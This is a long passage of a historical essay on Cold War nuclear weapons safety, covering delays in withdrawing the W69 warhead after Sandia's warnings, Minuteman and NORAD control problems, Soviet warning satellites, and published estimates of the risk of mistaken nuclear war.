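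In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, part of their review for Congress, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) put the chance that a single strong link would fail to isolate the warhead at less than one in 1,000. The chance that two independent links would both fail would be below one in a million, the official limit for an accident. A single fire could still affect both, so the design also needs the weak link.

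Another change, the use of insensitive high explosive, reduces the risk of plutonium contamination by making detonation much less likely. If the explosive in a typical warhead detonates, it can contaminate roughly 100 square kilometers with fine plutonium particles that people may inhale, even without a nuclear explosion. A fire that melts the warhead without detonating it contaminates about one square kilometer. Conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour, while insensitive explosive needs 1,200 or more.

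Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. When the Navy chose an explosive for its Trident II missile in 1983, it would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, accept a smaller yield, or give up perhaps a tenth of the range to use the insensitive kind. The Navy kept the conventional explosive, partly because officials thought a missile at a remote base or at sea posed little danger to the public.

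There was a real military argument against insensitive explosive, at least in some missiles, but a much weaker one against the electrical changes, which Drell and colleagues called "relatively simple and inexpensive." The first bomb with the new electrical system entered service in 1977. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had that system, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive.

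### The Fowler letter

Sandia acted quickly when the charring problem turned up in one of its newest designs, the W72 warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. The W72 contained a circuit board that had failed in the tests. The military had received about five of the warheads but had not yet deployed any. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the warheads, and engineers then added fuses to prevent the fault.

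Older weapons were harder to deal with because there were many more of them and they were already on alert. In 1973 Robert Peurifoy, Sandia's new director of weapon development, reviewed the bombs and missiles that aircraft carried and concluded that they needed urgent attention. He wanted to fit the new safety system to several older bombs, and his superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

At a meeting on 1 February 1974, some of Sandia's other leaders were indifferent to refitting the bombs. Tom Cook, who ran Sandia's California laboratory, and Albert Narath, the head of research, opposed it. They argued that a refit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to new research. Secrecy did not cause this refusal, since everybody in the room could hear the evidence.

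Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran military applications for the civilian agency responsible for building warheads. Graves and his staff listened but offered little support, so Fowler put the warning on record in his letter of 15 November 1974. He recommended that the government refit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with newer models. Until then, he wanted bombers to carry these weapons on alert only when national security absolutely required it.

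Some people at the Pentagon called it the Halloween letter because it shocked Donald Cotter, the defense official responsible for nuclear weapons. Cotter and Graves came to Sandia, where Spray showed them warhead parts damaged by fire or crushing. Both men were furious. The National Security Archive suggests that officials took the presentation as a challenge to how they managed the weapons. Spray and his colleagues kept giving it, and it became known as the Burned-Board Briefing. By mid-1985 they had given it about 245 times, to their own colleagues and around 800 people from outside Sandia, including generals and the civilian heads of military services. By 1990, some 5,000 people had seen it.

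Stevens describes the official response to Fowler's letter as mostly delay disguised as more studies, though he praises the technical work in the main study, a joint review of the whole arsenal in 1975 and 1976. At about the same time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study that left out the danger of accidental nuclear explosions. They never gave Sandia the results, although a Sandia employee had worked on the study full time.

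In 1985 a presidential panel under William Clark complained that the government had known since 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

Two accidents in September 1980 had shown what the engineers were worried about. On 15 September, a B-52 on alert with SRAMs at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire while its crew was starting the engines. It burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Three days later, a technician at a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that punctured the missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing an airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

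The Air Force could not hide a burning bomber or an exploding missile, but it would not confirm or deny that the Titan had been carrying a warhead. People near the two bases also had no way of knowing that engineers had been warning about fires on alert bombers for almost six years.

### How the W69 came off alert

The W69 warhead entered service in 1972 without the new electrical system, which Drell and colleagues say was developed that year. It also lacked insensitive explosive and a pit that could contain molten plutonium in a fuel fire. Kidder graded American warheads from A to D on these features and gave the W69 a D. He added that an old design was not necessarily unsafe, only below modern standards. But the SRAM missiles that carried the W69 sat on bombers near runways, where another aircraft might crash into them, and crews practised starting the bombers' engines with the missiles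 on board.

In early 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons program. He asked Wade to arrange for the Nuclear Weapons Council, a senior body shared by the Energy and Defense departments, to visit Sandia and hear about the danger. Wade did not reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the Energy Department's under secretary, who agreed that it was serious and thought the secretaries of both departments should already have heard about it. The under secretary told Welber that Wade was the right person to deal with it. Wade and his Pentagon counterpart, Robert Barker, then exchanged letters that Stevens considered evasive.

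That summer an outside panel led by Gordon Moe reviewed the Energy Department's nuclear safety work. It found that "attention to safety has waned" and that the chance of a nuclear weapon accident would remain unacceptably high until the government dealt with the known problems. Welber sent one more warning before he retired in 1989. The draft was addressed to the under secretary, but Welber softened it and sent it to Wade instead, hoping to preserve good relations. He got no answer. That year Sandia's staff also tried to put the W69 into the annual safety report to the president and met "a wall of resistance" from officers on Barker's and Wade's staffs.

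Senator John Glenn got further, almost by chance. While campaigning in New Mexico for a fellow senator, he visited Sandia on 26 April 1989 and heard Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, had heard it, and said he would raise it with Watkins on their upcoming trip. The Energy Department then hired Moe to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's boss refused to pay for the trip. Narath, now Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting instead and agreed to the trip only after some argument.

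Officials still did not take the missile off alert. A new safety committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council commissioned a study of the W69, and Barker required the study to estimate specific probabilities. This requirement probably favoured delay, because nobody had good data on how often a burning warhead would explode. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full report from which Drell and his colleagues took their article, recommended the opposite burden of proof, so that in a dispute somebody would have to prove that a weapon is safe.

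On 27 February 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories raised safety concerns at a House hearing. In early May members of Congress were arranging an independent review. On 23 May the Washington Post published the first of six articles. The same day, the directors told a Senate committee that the SRAM should come off alert bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*. Narath, who had opposed the refit in 1974, said he would like to see less exposure of the missiles.

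Energy officials told the same hearing that all the weapons were now safe. John Nuckolls, the director of the Livermore laboratory, told reporters that the odds of an accident with the missiles were much less than one in 100. Such odds mean little without a time period. For example, a hypothetical one-in-1,000 chance each year would add up to about 1.5 percent over the fifteen and a half years since Fowler's letter. That is a lot to risk when a new order could remove most of the danger.

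On 8 June Cheney took the SRAM off alert bombers while the Air Force finished its study. The study confirmed that the weapon was not safe enough, and in December Cheney made the ban on peacetime loading permanent. Drell and his colleagues published their findings the same month. Moe's persistence seems to have annoyed people at his employer, which did a lot of military work, and he left the firm for several years.

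### Was secrecy to blame?

The flawed weapons stayed in service for more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter mainly because officials who knew about the flaw had other priorities. Secrecy doesn't explain why Sandia's management council rejected the refit in 1974, or why Wade did not answer letters in 1988, because they all had clearances and could have asked for as much evidence as they wanted.

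Unsafe weapons stayed in service partly because of money. The program for improving old weapons had a limited budget, and officials gave priority to building new ones. The W69 always seemed to have a replacement on the way, most recently the SRAM II, so refitting it could look like a waste. But a limited budget was a poor excuse for leaving it on alert. Kidder pointed out that the government could reduce the danger by keeping nuclear weapons off aircraft that were near busy runways, refueling, or starting their engines. This would have lowered readiness but required no new warheads.

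Divided responsibility made the delay worse. The Energy Department and its predecessors designed the warheads, while the armed services deployed them and would lose readiness if unsafe ones were withdrawn. The services also chaired the groups that reviewed weapon safety and supplied most of the members. Between 1960 and 1975, members of these groups filed about fifty dissenting opinions, and the only civilian with a vote filed or joined more than 90 percent of them. For more than three years before October 1990, the top weapons job at the Energy Department was vacant or held by an acting official, which probably weakened the department in arguments with the Pentagon.

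The Energy and Defense Departments could reach different decisions even with the same information. After a study in the 1970s found that flying weapons containing plutonium was risky, the civilian agency stopped flying them. By 1990 the Energy Department flew only warheads with insensitive explosive, while the Defense Department still had no such restriction.

The government responded quickly to some problems under the same secrecy. In early 1988 investigators found that the W79, a nuclear artillery shell, might burst open if struck hard in a sensitive spot. By 1990 the government was modifying some of its artillery shells, and the House Armed Services Committee's panel praised its rapid response.

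| Safety problem | Who knew | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Charred circuits in the new W72 | Sandia and the officials it told | Recall and repair of about five warheads |
| Charred circuits in older air-delivered weapons | About 5,000 people at briefings by 1990 | First modifications in 1984; W69 off alert in 1990 |
| A sensitive spot in the W79 artillery shell | Officials from 1988, the public from 1990 | Modification of some artillery shells by 1990 |
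| Plutonium from missile-defence sites near cities | The public from about 1969 | A joint safety group and new research |

In the last case, disclosure prompted the kind of outside questions about safety that secrecy prevented in the others. In the late 1960s the Army announced where it planned to put nuclear-armed missile defences. University groups and members of Congress, especially around Chicago and Boston, then asked its officers safety questions they had not expected. Residents did not need to know how the warheads worked to ask what would happen if one burned. The Army's program manager set up a joint safety group with the Atomic Energy Commission so that his officers would have answers, and experts from Los Alamos and Sandia began working together on how plutonium would spread and whom it would harm. Stevens found it somewhat embarrassing that the model they used appeared about six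 years after the field experiments it drew on.

People living near bomber bases could not ask the same questions about the W69. Secrecy limited the discussion to people with clearances, most of whom worked for organizations that had built the weapon, wanted it on alert or would have to pay for the repairs. It also made official reassurance hard to challenge. For most of the sixteen years before May 1990, there was no public argument about the weapons, so officials did not have to answer critics in public. When Energy Department officials said that month that all the weapons were safe, the laboratory directors publicly contradicted them the same day.

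The effect of the newspaper articles is less clear. Cheney had apparently heard the warning in 1989 but acted only after the Washington Post published it, and Stevens recalls that the Post also reported a Pentagon decision to leave the SRAM on alert. This suggests publicity changed the outcome, but an Energy official said at the Senate hearing that the missile would "probably" come off alert, and Congress had begun its own inquiry before the first article appeared.

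The Cold War was also ending. By the summer of 1990, a bomber force with fewer missiles on alert was much less alarming than it would have been in 1980, so publicity ten years earlier might have achieved less. Newer computers had also made three-dimensional calculations practical since about 1988, and these showed that the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed. The laboratories themselves had therefore only recently learned some of what worried Congress in 1990.

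Secrecy seems to have done more to prolong the delay than to cause it. Peurifoy could appeal to only a few officials, and when they refused, he could not lawfully take the details to anyone without a clearance. Glenn could take the matter further because he was a senator, but he heard about it only because he happened to visit.

### Could officials have published the warnings?

There were good reasons to keep much of this information secret. A full account of how an electrical fault could detonate a warhead would include facts that another country could use about its firing system, and perhaps about the arrangement of its explosive. Secrecy could also protect against insiders. In 1961 Stevens himself had warned that the military's manuals were thorough enough to teach a disloyal insider how to misuse a bomb. He recommended giving copies to fewer people and leaving out unnecessary detail.

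A public list of weapons that might explode in a fire could also help a saboteur choose a target. Soviet planners might have found it useful to know that the United States had doubts about part of its bomber force, although they could hardly have exploited a fault that was dangerous only in an accident.

None of this required officials to keep the whole problem secret. Engineers had already used an imaginary stove to explain, without showing anyone a warhead, why failures in a complicated circuit were impossible to predict. Officials could have said that charred plastic conducts electricity, that older bombs lacked a safeguard against this, and that the government was keeping those bombs off alert until it had fixed them. Keeping them off alert would also have addressed the risk from the saboteur, since there would have been no loaded bomber to set on fire.

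In 1990, Drell and his colleagues put their discussion of individual weapons in a classified section of their report but published the general findings, including how strong and weak links work. Kidder's 1991 report went further and graded every type of warhead by name, with asterisks in place of some of the test yields. If these reports were safe to publish, a shorter warning that named no weapons would probably have been safe in 1975. The Cold War might have justified more caution about naming the affected weapons, but it doesn't explain keeping the general problem secret.

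Independent review was also possible without publication. The House Armed Services Committee's panel wanted teams of experts who had not helped to develop a weapon to look for faults in it. If they could not settle a disagreement with the designers, they could take it to the secretaries of defense and energy. The panel also recommended a small advisory committee of experienced outsiders, similar to one that Britain already had. All these reviewers would work in secret to protect the designs. This would have been a clear improvement on Peurifoy's unanswered letters, though Cheney's delay after his briefing suggests that warning senior officials is not always enough.

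Stevens ran into the same secrecy when he wrote his history. He aimed for the lowest level of restriction so that people throughout the nuclear weapons program could read it, but reviewers decided it was too detailed. He prepared a shorter version and told readers with clearances that the full one included the outcomes of "certain contentious but classified events." The Energy Department then classified the shorter version too. The National Security Archive requested it in 2014 and published the copy it received, with deletions, in 2022. Some of the missing passages may well describe how warheads work. But much of the remaining text covers meetings, unanswered letters and who objected to what, and it is hard to see how any of that could have helped another country build a bomb.

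## Did the arms race outrun the systems meant to control the weapons?

Officials left the W69 on alert bombers partly because they expected a new missile to replace it. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that this was common. New weapons had priority over repairs, so many warheads that fell short of current safety criteria stayed in service while the military waited for their successors. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements," and the people who set those requirements mostly wanted yield, payload and range.

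A broader charge against the arms race is that both countries fielded weapons faster than they could build reliable ways to control them. Engineers may have left out safeguards to meet deadlines, or officials may have spent freely on missiles while neglecting the computers and satellites that supported them. A slower race would have given engineers more time, but it would not necessarily have made officials pay more attention to those supporting systems.

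### A missile gap that did not exist

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November a panel appointed by President Eisenhower warned him that Soviet missiles might leave the Strategic Air Command (SAC) almost defenseless by 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, recalled in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that by mid-1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. He doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's generous plan.

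The estimates fell as American satellites photographed more of the Soviet Union. In June 1961 a national intelligence estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. The September estimate was 10 to 25. Ellsberg remembered hearing of four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had boasted of turning missiles out like sausages, but he had decided not to build many of the first model, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch.

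The United States would have had intercontinental missiles even without the mistaken belief in a missile gap, because the Atlas missile had been a top national priority since 1955. The belief probably had more effect on how quickly the country built missiles and how many it built. In March 1961 President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, asked Congress for money to build Polaris submarines sooner and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles, although McNamara had already told reporters that he saw no gap.

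Nobody cut the program back after the September 1961 estimate. The Air Force was planning for 600 Minutemen that month, and by 1967 it had about 1,000. Better intelligence in 1958 might have slowed the buildup, but by 1961 it no longer depended on the fear that had started it.

### Fifty missiles at a time

The Minuteman gained most from this urgency, and its launch controls are the clearest evidence of what haste did to safety. Each squadron had fifty missiles in unattended silos, connected by buried cables to five underground control centers. In the original design, a squadron could fire all fifty or none. Officers could not interrupt the sequence, even if they learned that the first missile had been launched by mistake.

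John Rubel, a senior research official at the Pentagon, sent the Air Force a memorandum about the Minuteman missile in November 1960, and McNamara took up the matter the following year. The Air Force then appointed a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later ran NASA. The committee's findings are in the Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961).

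The Pentagon's existing safety rules mainly covered how people should handle nuclear weapons, but a Minuteman squadron was more like one big computer. About 1,000 wires ran from each control center, carrying maintenance signals as well as launch commands. The designers had set an extraordinarily small limit on the probability of an accidental launch. Fletcher's committee thought such numbers meant very little, because the chance that the analysts had overlooked the worst failure was probably much greater. The committee's engineers roughly estimated that random signals from one kind of electrical fault could trigger a launch in about fifteen hours, though they wanted to test this. They also remarked that the only really effective safety test would be 600 missiles standing ready across the northern United States.

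The committee also thought the usual two-person rule was too weak. It might be enough for a bomber, but here a mistake or a conspiracy could launch fifty missiles at once.

The schedule made all this harder to fix. The Air Force was developing, testing and deploying Minuteman at the same time, a practice it called concurrency. The program's managers had orders to have one missile ready by July 1962 and the first wing of 150 by July 1963. A major design change could take two years to reach the field, so a change proposed in September 1961 might arrive more than a year after the first missile. The managers took safety seriously and had hired outside engineers to look for failures. But the managers' main job was to keep to the schedule, and the committee found them "necessarily reluctant to recommend changes."

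Starting with a single missile was risky because several safeguards worked only once the whole squadron was in place. The committee called the period between the first missile and the fiftieth "extremely dangerous." In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert in Montana. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, only one control center was ready, so crews improvised a way around the rule that a second center must agree to a launch.

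The committee's main recommendation was a separate switch that would keep each missile disabled until an officer received an order to enable it. Posting someone with a switch beside every silo would have been safest, but it would have doubled the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for one switch in each control center, covering ten missiles. The Air Force could install it in time for the first wing and finish refitting earlier missiles by the third wing. The switch also let officers hold back some missiles while launching others, which McNamara wanted for his own reasons.

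Haste does not explain the original flaws. According to the U.S. Air Force report, designers could have included every proposed safety feature two or three years earlier, when they conceived the missile. But the early design reviews had drawn on advice from SAC, not from the Defense Department or the president's science advisers, who would have asked for different things. Given more time, the same people might have made the same mistakes.

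### NORAD's late computers

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were years late, so it is hard to blame those alarms on a rushed program. NORAD began planning better computers in 1966, as soon as its first ones started work, and expected to have the new system running by 1976. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the system was still unfinished and five years behind schedule.

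GAO blamed two decisions. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Air Force told NORAD to use the same standard computers as other military commands. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) notes that NORAD had concluded these would be inadequate. They were poorly suited to processing information as it arrived, which is most of what a missile warning center does. NORAD had to postpone 49 of its warning requirements indefinitely because the computers lacked capacity, and it spent almost a quarter of its software resources making the standard programs respond quickly enough.

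The other decision was to divide the work among eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The main program office was in Massachusetts, but the computers were inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD's commander asked three times for the office to move closer, without success. In 1975 the Air Force moved the program's managers to Colorado but left the people who controlled many of the contracts in Massachusetts. An independent review in 1977 recommended putting one manager in charge of all the contracts, but the Air Force office in Massachusetts rejected the idea.

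Buying the computers took 34 months, which was normal for the Air Force. Getting them to work would take another 121 months on the 1981 timetable, about four times as long as usual.

GAO traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and missing checks on the messages NORAD sent out, and did not attribute them to the delay. But NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used to watch for missiles, and in November 1979 a simulated attack entered the live system as a result. NORAD then built a separate test facility for $16 million. The shelters planned at the time for the MX missile would have cost about 2,700 times as much, so cost is very unlikely to have kept NORAD from building the facility sooner.

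Improvement was slow even after the alarms. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) found that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that false events continued. The main center was still waiting for a power supply that would keep its computers running through an interruption. A year later, GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) reported that NORAD and the other command centers still processed and displayed warnings differently, a serious weakness when officers need to compare screens to decide whether an attack is real.

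By 1990 the Air Force was under pressure to finish replacing NORAD's computers and was postponing some requirements to stay within its short-term budget and schedule. GAO warned in *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated* (1991) that this would push more of the work into the later stages and make further delays more likely. Haste had become part of the problem, but by then the effort to give NORAD adequate computers was more than twenty years old, and for most of that time the main problem was that nobody with enough authority treated it as urgent.

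### Soviet warning satellites

The Soviet Union had more reason to hurry. It started its early-warning satellite program at the end of the 1960s to catch up with the United States, according to *Early warning satellites in Russia* (2005).

The first Soviet early-warning satellites were very unreliable. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that of the thirteen launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. Eleven of the first 31 were lost this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

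The system began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, although its spacecraft and software still had problems. The alarm that Petrov doubted came the next year. Investigators later attributed it to software that did not handle reflected sunlight properly.

The satellites therefore went on duty before they were reliable, but it is less clear that haste was the reason. Ten years had passed since the first launch, and the system had been in limited use for the last four. Two large new radars in the Soviet warning network were also late, entering service in 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule. In 1979 the government ordered a second generation of satellites, which could spot a missile against the Earth as well as against black space, but it did not launch one until 1991. Podvig blames the delay on problems with the first satellites.

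I think the simplest explanation is that the technology was difficult and Soviet leaders preferred a poor warning system to none. That can be reasonable, because a sensor that often fails is still useful if officers treat its reports with suspicion and have time to check them. It becomes dangerous when commanders rely on it to launch their missiles before an incoming attack destroys them.

Podvig's history suggests that Soviet commanders did not depend that heavily on the warning system. They wanted it to detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate, but did not require it to catch isolated launches or cover every possible launch area. An officer who understood this had good reason to doubt a report of five missiles.

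### Flaws that reviewers caught

Fletcher's committee suspected in 1961 that the Polaris submarine missile had safety problems like Minuteman's and recommended a similar review. A later review found a flaw that could have let a crew member launch a Polaris A-3 without orders. According to the National Security Archive, Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission argued that the Navy's first repair was not enough, and Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, agreed. The Navy then had to make changes across the fleet, so it had evidently sent the missile to sea before fixing the flaw.

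Stevens raised objections about the Pershing II while the Army was still planning its deployment. The Army intended the missile's computerized countdowns to prevent human error, but a drill that stopped one second before takeoff was uncomfortably close to a real launch. Fletcher's engineers had warned about this kind of problem twenty years earlier, noting that major weapons accidents had happened most often during tests and exercises, because crews had removed one or more safeguards.

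The National Security Archive's account does not attribute either flaw to a rushed schedule. In both cases the person who objected worked outside the service that would operate the weapon and had a formal role in reviewing it. The Minuteman's designers did not receive this kind of criticism at the start.

### What the new weapons improved

Slowing the arms race would also have kept older weapons in service longer, and some of them were less safe. The Minuteman burned solid fuel, which PopMatters' *The Missile Next Door* describes as far more stable than the liquid fuel in the Atlas and Titan missiles. A Titan exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. If the United States had stopped building missiles in 1960 to perfect its launch controls, it would have been left with liquid-fueled missiles and bombers on runways.

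New warheads were also the easiest place for engineers to add better safety devices, since refitting an old warhead meant taking it out of service and finding money in a small budget. The House Armed Services Committee's panel credited the Defense and Energy departments with steady improvement. No accident with an American weapon had scattered plutonium between the end of airborne alert in 1968 and the panel's 1990 report. The record is good, although the bomber fire at Grand Forks shows that luck contributed to it.

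Missile submarines were the most valuable result of the rush to build missiles. Because they could survive a first strike, a president did not have to fire anything on a doubtful warning. According to *Minuteman missile*, an Air Force paper called "The Puzzle of Polaris" suggested that submarines made the Air Force's own missiles unnecessary if the aim was to threaten Soviet cities. Building Polaris quickly probably reduced the risk of a mistaken war, even if the fear behind it was exaggerated and the Polaris missile had a flaw.

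But the United States never took full advantage of this. It kept building silo missiles, and the last of them, the MX, entered service without the protection planners had designed for it. The Pentagon had planned to move MX missiles among thousands of shelters, but Nevada and Utah rejected the plan. The Arms Control Association recounts that the Pentagon then put 50 of the missiles in Minuteman silos and adopted launch under attack on an "interim" basis for all its silo missiles. The MX lacked its planned protection more because of local opposition and cost than because of haste.

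New weapons were not always safer, either. The Trident II was the Navy's most modern missile in 1990, but its warheads lacked insensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The House panel thought experts had learned since the 1983 design choices how uncertain they were about the chance that a handling accident would scatter plutonium. Warhead production had stopped because the factory that made the plutonium cores was shut, so the panel asked whether the government should use the time to redesign the missile.

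## Did these measures raise the total risk of nuclear war?

The Cold War's security measures led to crashes, false alarms and unsafe warheads, but a measure that creates serious dangers can still be worth having if it deters an attack. Judging a measure requires comparing the risk it added with the risk it removed.

If a deliberate nuclear war and a mistaken one would do the same harm, a measure lowers the total risk only if it cuts the chance of deliberate attack by more than it adds to the chance of accident. If the harms differ, each change counts in proportion to its harm, so the measure helps only if

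(cut in chance of attack × harm of attack) > (added chance of accident × harm of accident)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a mistaken war is 0.1 percent a year and that going on high alert raises it by 0.2 percentage points. Whether the alert is worthwhile depends on the rival.

| Invented example | Deliberate attack, per year | Mistaken war, per year | Total, per year | Chance of war within 40 years |
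|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival, normal alert | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 57% |
| Hostile rival, high alert | 1% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 41% |
| Cautious rival, normal alert | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 21% |
| Cautious rival, high alert | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 24% |

High alert triples the accident risk in both cases. Against the hostile rival, it still lowers the total risk because it cuts the risk of attack by a full percentage point. Against the cautious rival, it cuts that risk by only a tenth of a point, so the total risk rises, even though deliberate attack remains a larger risk than an accident.

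A measure also can't remove more risk than there is. If submarines at sea have already cut the chance of a deliberate attack to 0.1 percent a year, an alert that adds 0.2 percentage points of accident risk raises the total even if it prevents every deliberate attack.

The answer can change if some of these events would do more harm than others. Against the cautious rival, high alert would be worthwhile if a deliberate attack were more than twice as destructive as a mistaken war. That assumption is hard to defend, because either would probably end in a full nuclear exchange. But a single bomb exploding in a crash would do far less harm than a war. If it did a hundredth as much, 0.2 points of added accident risk would be equivalent to only 0.002 points of added war risk, unless somebody mistook the explosion for an attack.

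Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, objects to multiplying likelihood by harm because an unlikely war between states and a more likely but smaller terrorist attack could give the same product but call for different policies. The objection is weaker when both dangers are full-scale wars between the same two countries.

Treating attack and accident as separate risks is also a simplification. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) adds the rate of intentional war to the rate of war by mistake. The first is how often serious threats arise, multiplied by the chance that a threat provokes an intentional first strike. The second is how often a government wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, multiplied by the chance that it fires. A crisis can raise all four numbers, so a measure that frightens the other side may increase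 the risk of both kinds of war, while a hidden submarine can reduce both risks. The model is meant to cover every route to nuclear war, but the paper gives no estimates because the researchers thought any would be largely guesswork.

### How large was the accident risk?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed of the few public attempts to measure the accident risk. It covers only wars in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack, so it leaves out unauthorized launches and accidental explosions.

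They used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. In calm times, a false alarm can cause a war only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers pass it on to a missile attack conference, and the president decides to fire. Multiplying the yearly number of alarms this serious by the chance of each later step gives the yearly rate of mistaken wars by this route.

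NORAD was so worried about sabotage that in a crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. The researchers therefore assumed that during a crisis a lesser alarm could also reach the president if officers had not explained it in time. They also allowed for a terrorist's nuclear bomb that looked like an attack by the other country, but found that this mattered much less than ordinary false alarms.

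Nobody knows the right values, so they gave each input a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing one value from each range.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences about possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | The same records |
| Chance that a crisis begins in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
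| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time needed to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier studies |
| Chance that a leader fires on a serious false alarm in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | One case, in 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

The average estimate was a 2 percent chance of mistaken war per year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Nine-tenths of the results fell between 0.02 percent and 7 percent, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never fire on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

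Crises therefore account for about half the average risk, although with these inputs the two countries spend an average of only about half a day a year in a crisis. This fits Nitze's view that a crisis was the worst time to rely on launch on warning.

The results depend heavily on how long leaders have to decide. If officers need 3.5 minutes on average to explain an alarm, and the times vary as the researchers assumed, about 0.3 percent of alarms will still be unexplained at a 20-minute deadline, compared with 42 percent at a 3-minute deadline. The researchers estimated that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If each country secretly took its forces off high alert half the time, it would instead fall to 0.5 percent.

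The least convincing inputs are the probabilities that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues first treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the one case they knew of, Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995. This gives an average of one in three. If leaders had held back in n such alarms, the average would be 1 ÷ (n + 2). This is a standard method when little is known, but a president who would start a nuclear war on every third serious false alarm seems very reckless. If the true probability were 1 in 100, the calm-time part of the estimate would shrink about thirtyfold.

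Under the same method, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that officers keep them from escalating.

The alarm records are old too, since NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The researchers also had to assume Soviet and Russian warning systems worked much like American ones. They thought some of their inputs were probably too high, but that the routes they had left out might make the total too low. They trusted the ranges more than any single number.

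Other estimates don't narrow the range much. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated the annual risk of full-scale war arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba. He assumed 0.06 events a year that might start such a crisis, a one-in-three chance that each one did, a 10 to 50 percent chance that the crisis led to the use of a nuclear weapon, and another 10 to 50 percent chance that this led to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. But Hellman had only three possible starting events to work from, and no historical cases for the last two steps. He put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at roughly 1 percent a year. That is close to the median in the 2013 study, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Barrett's group took its estimate of how often crises occur from him.

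Later work has mostly been about method. Barrett's 2016 RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, returned to the danger of a war that begins with a misread event. In the book Scouras edited, Hellman explains why the methods engineers use for nuclear power plants don't transfer directly to nuclear war. A cooling pump either works or has failed, but a crisis can be more or less serious, and it is hard to say when it has become a failure. Scouras concludes that the published estimates differ widely and are all of questionable validity.

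The 2013 estimate can still be used in the test, because it is roughly the accident risk added by being ready to launch on warning. Every war in the model starts with a leader firing before any warheads land, so two countries committed to riding out an attack would face almost none of these wars. If the median is right and accidental and deliberate wars are equally harmful, this readiness had to cut the annual chance of deliberate attack by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is a very demanding standard. At the bottom of the range, a cut of 0.02 points would have been enough, which is easy to meet. Barrett and colleagues did not recommend lowering alert levels based on their model, because somebody would first have to assess the effect on intentional war.

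### What do decades without nuclear war prove?

There was no nuclear war in the 42 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, but that does not prove the yearly risk was tiny.

If the risk was the same every year and each year was independent, the chance of getting through 42 years is (1 − p)^42, where p is the yearly risk. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that the record does not rule out at the usual 95 percent confidence:

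p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.069

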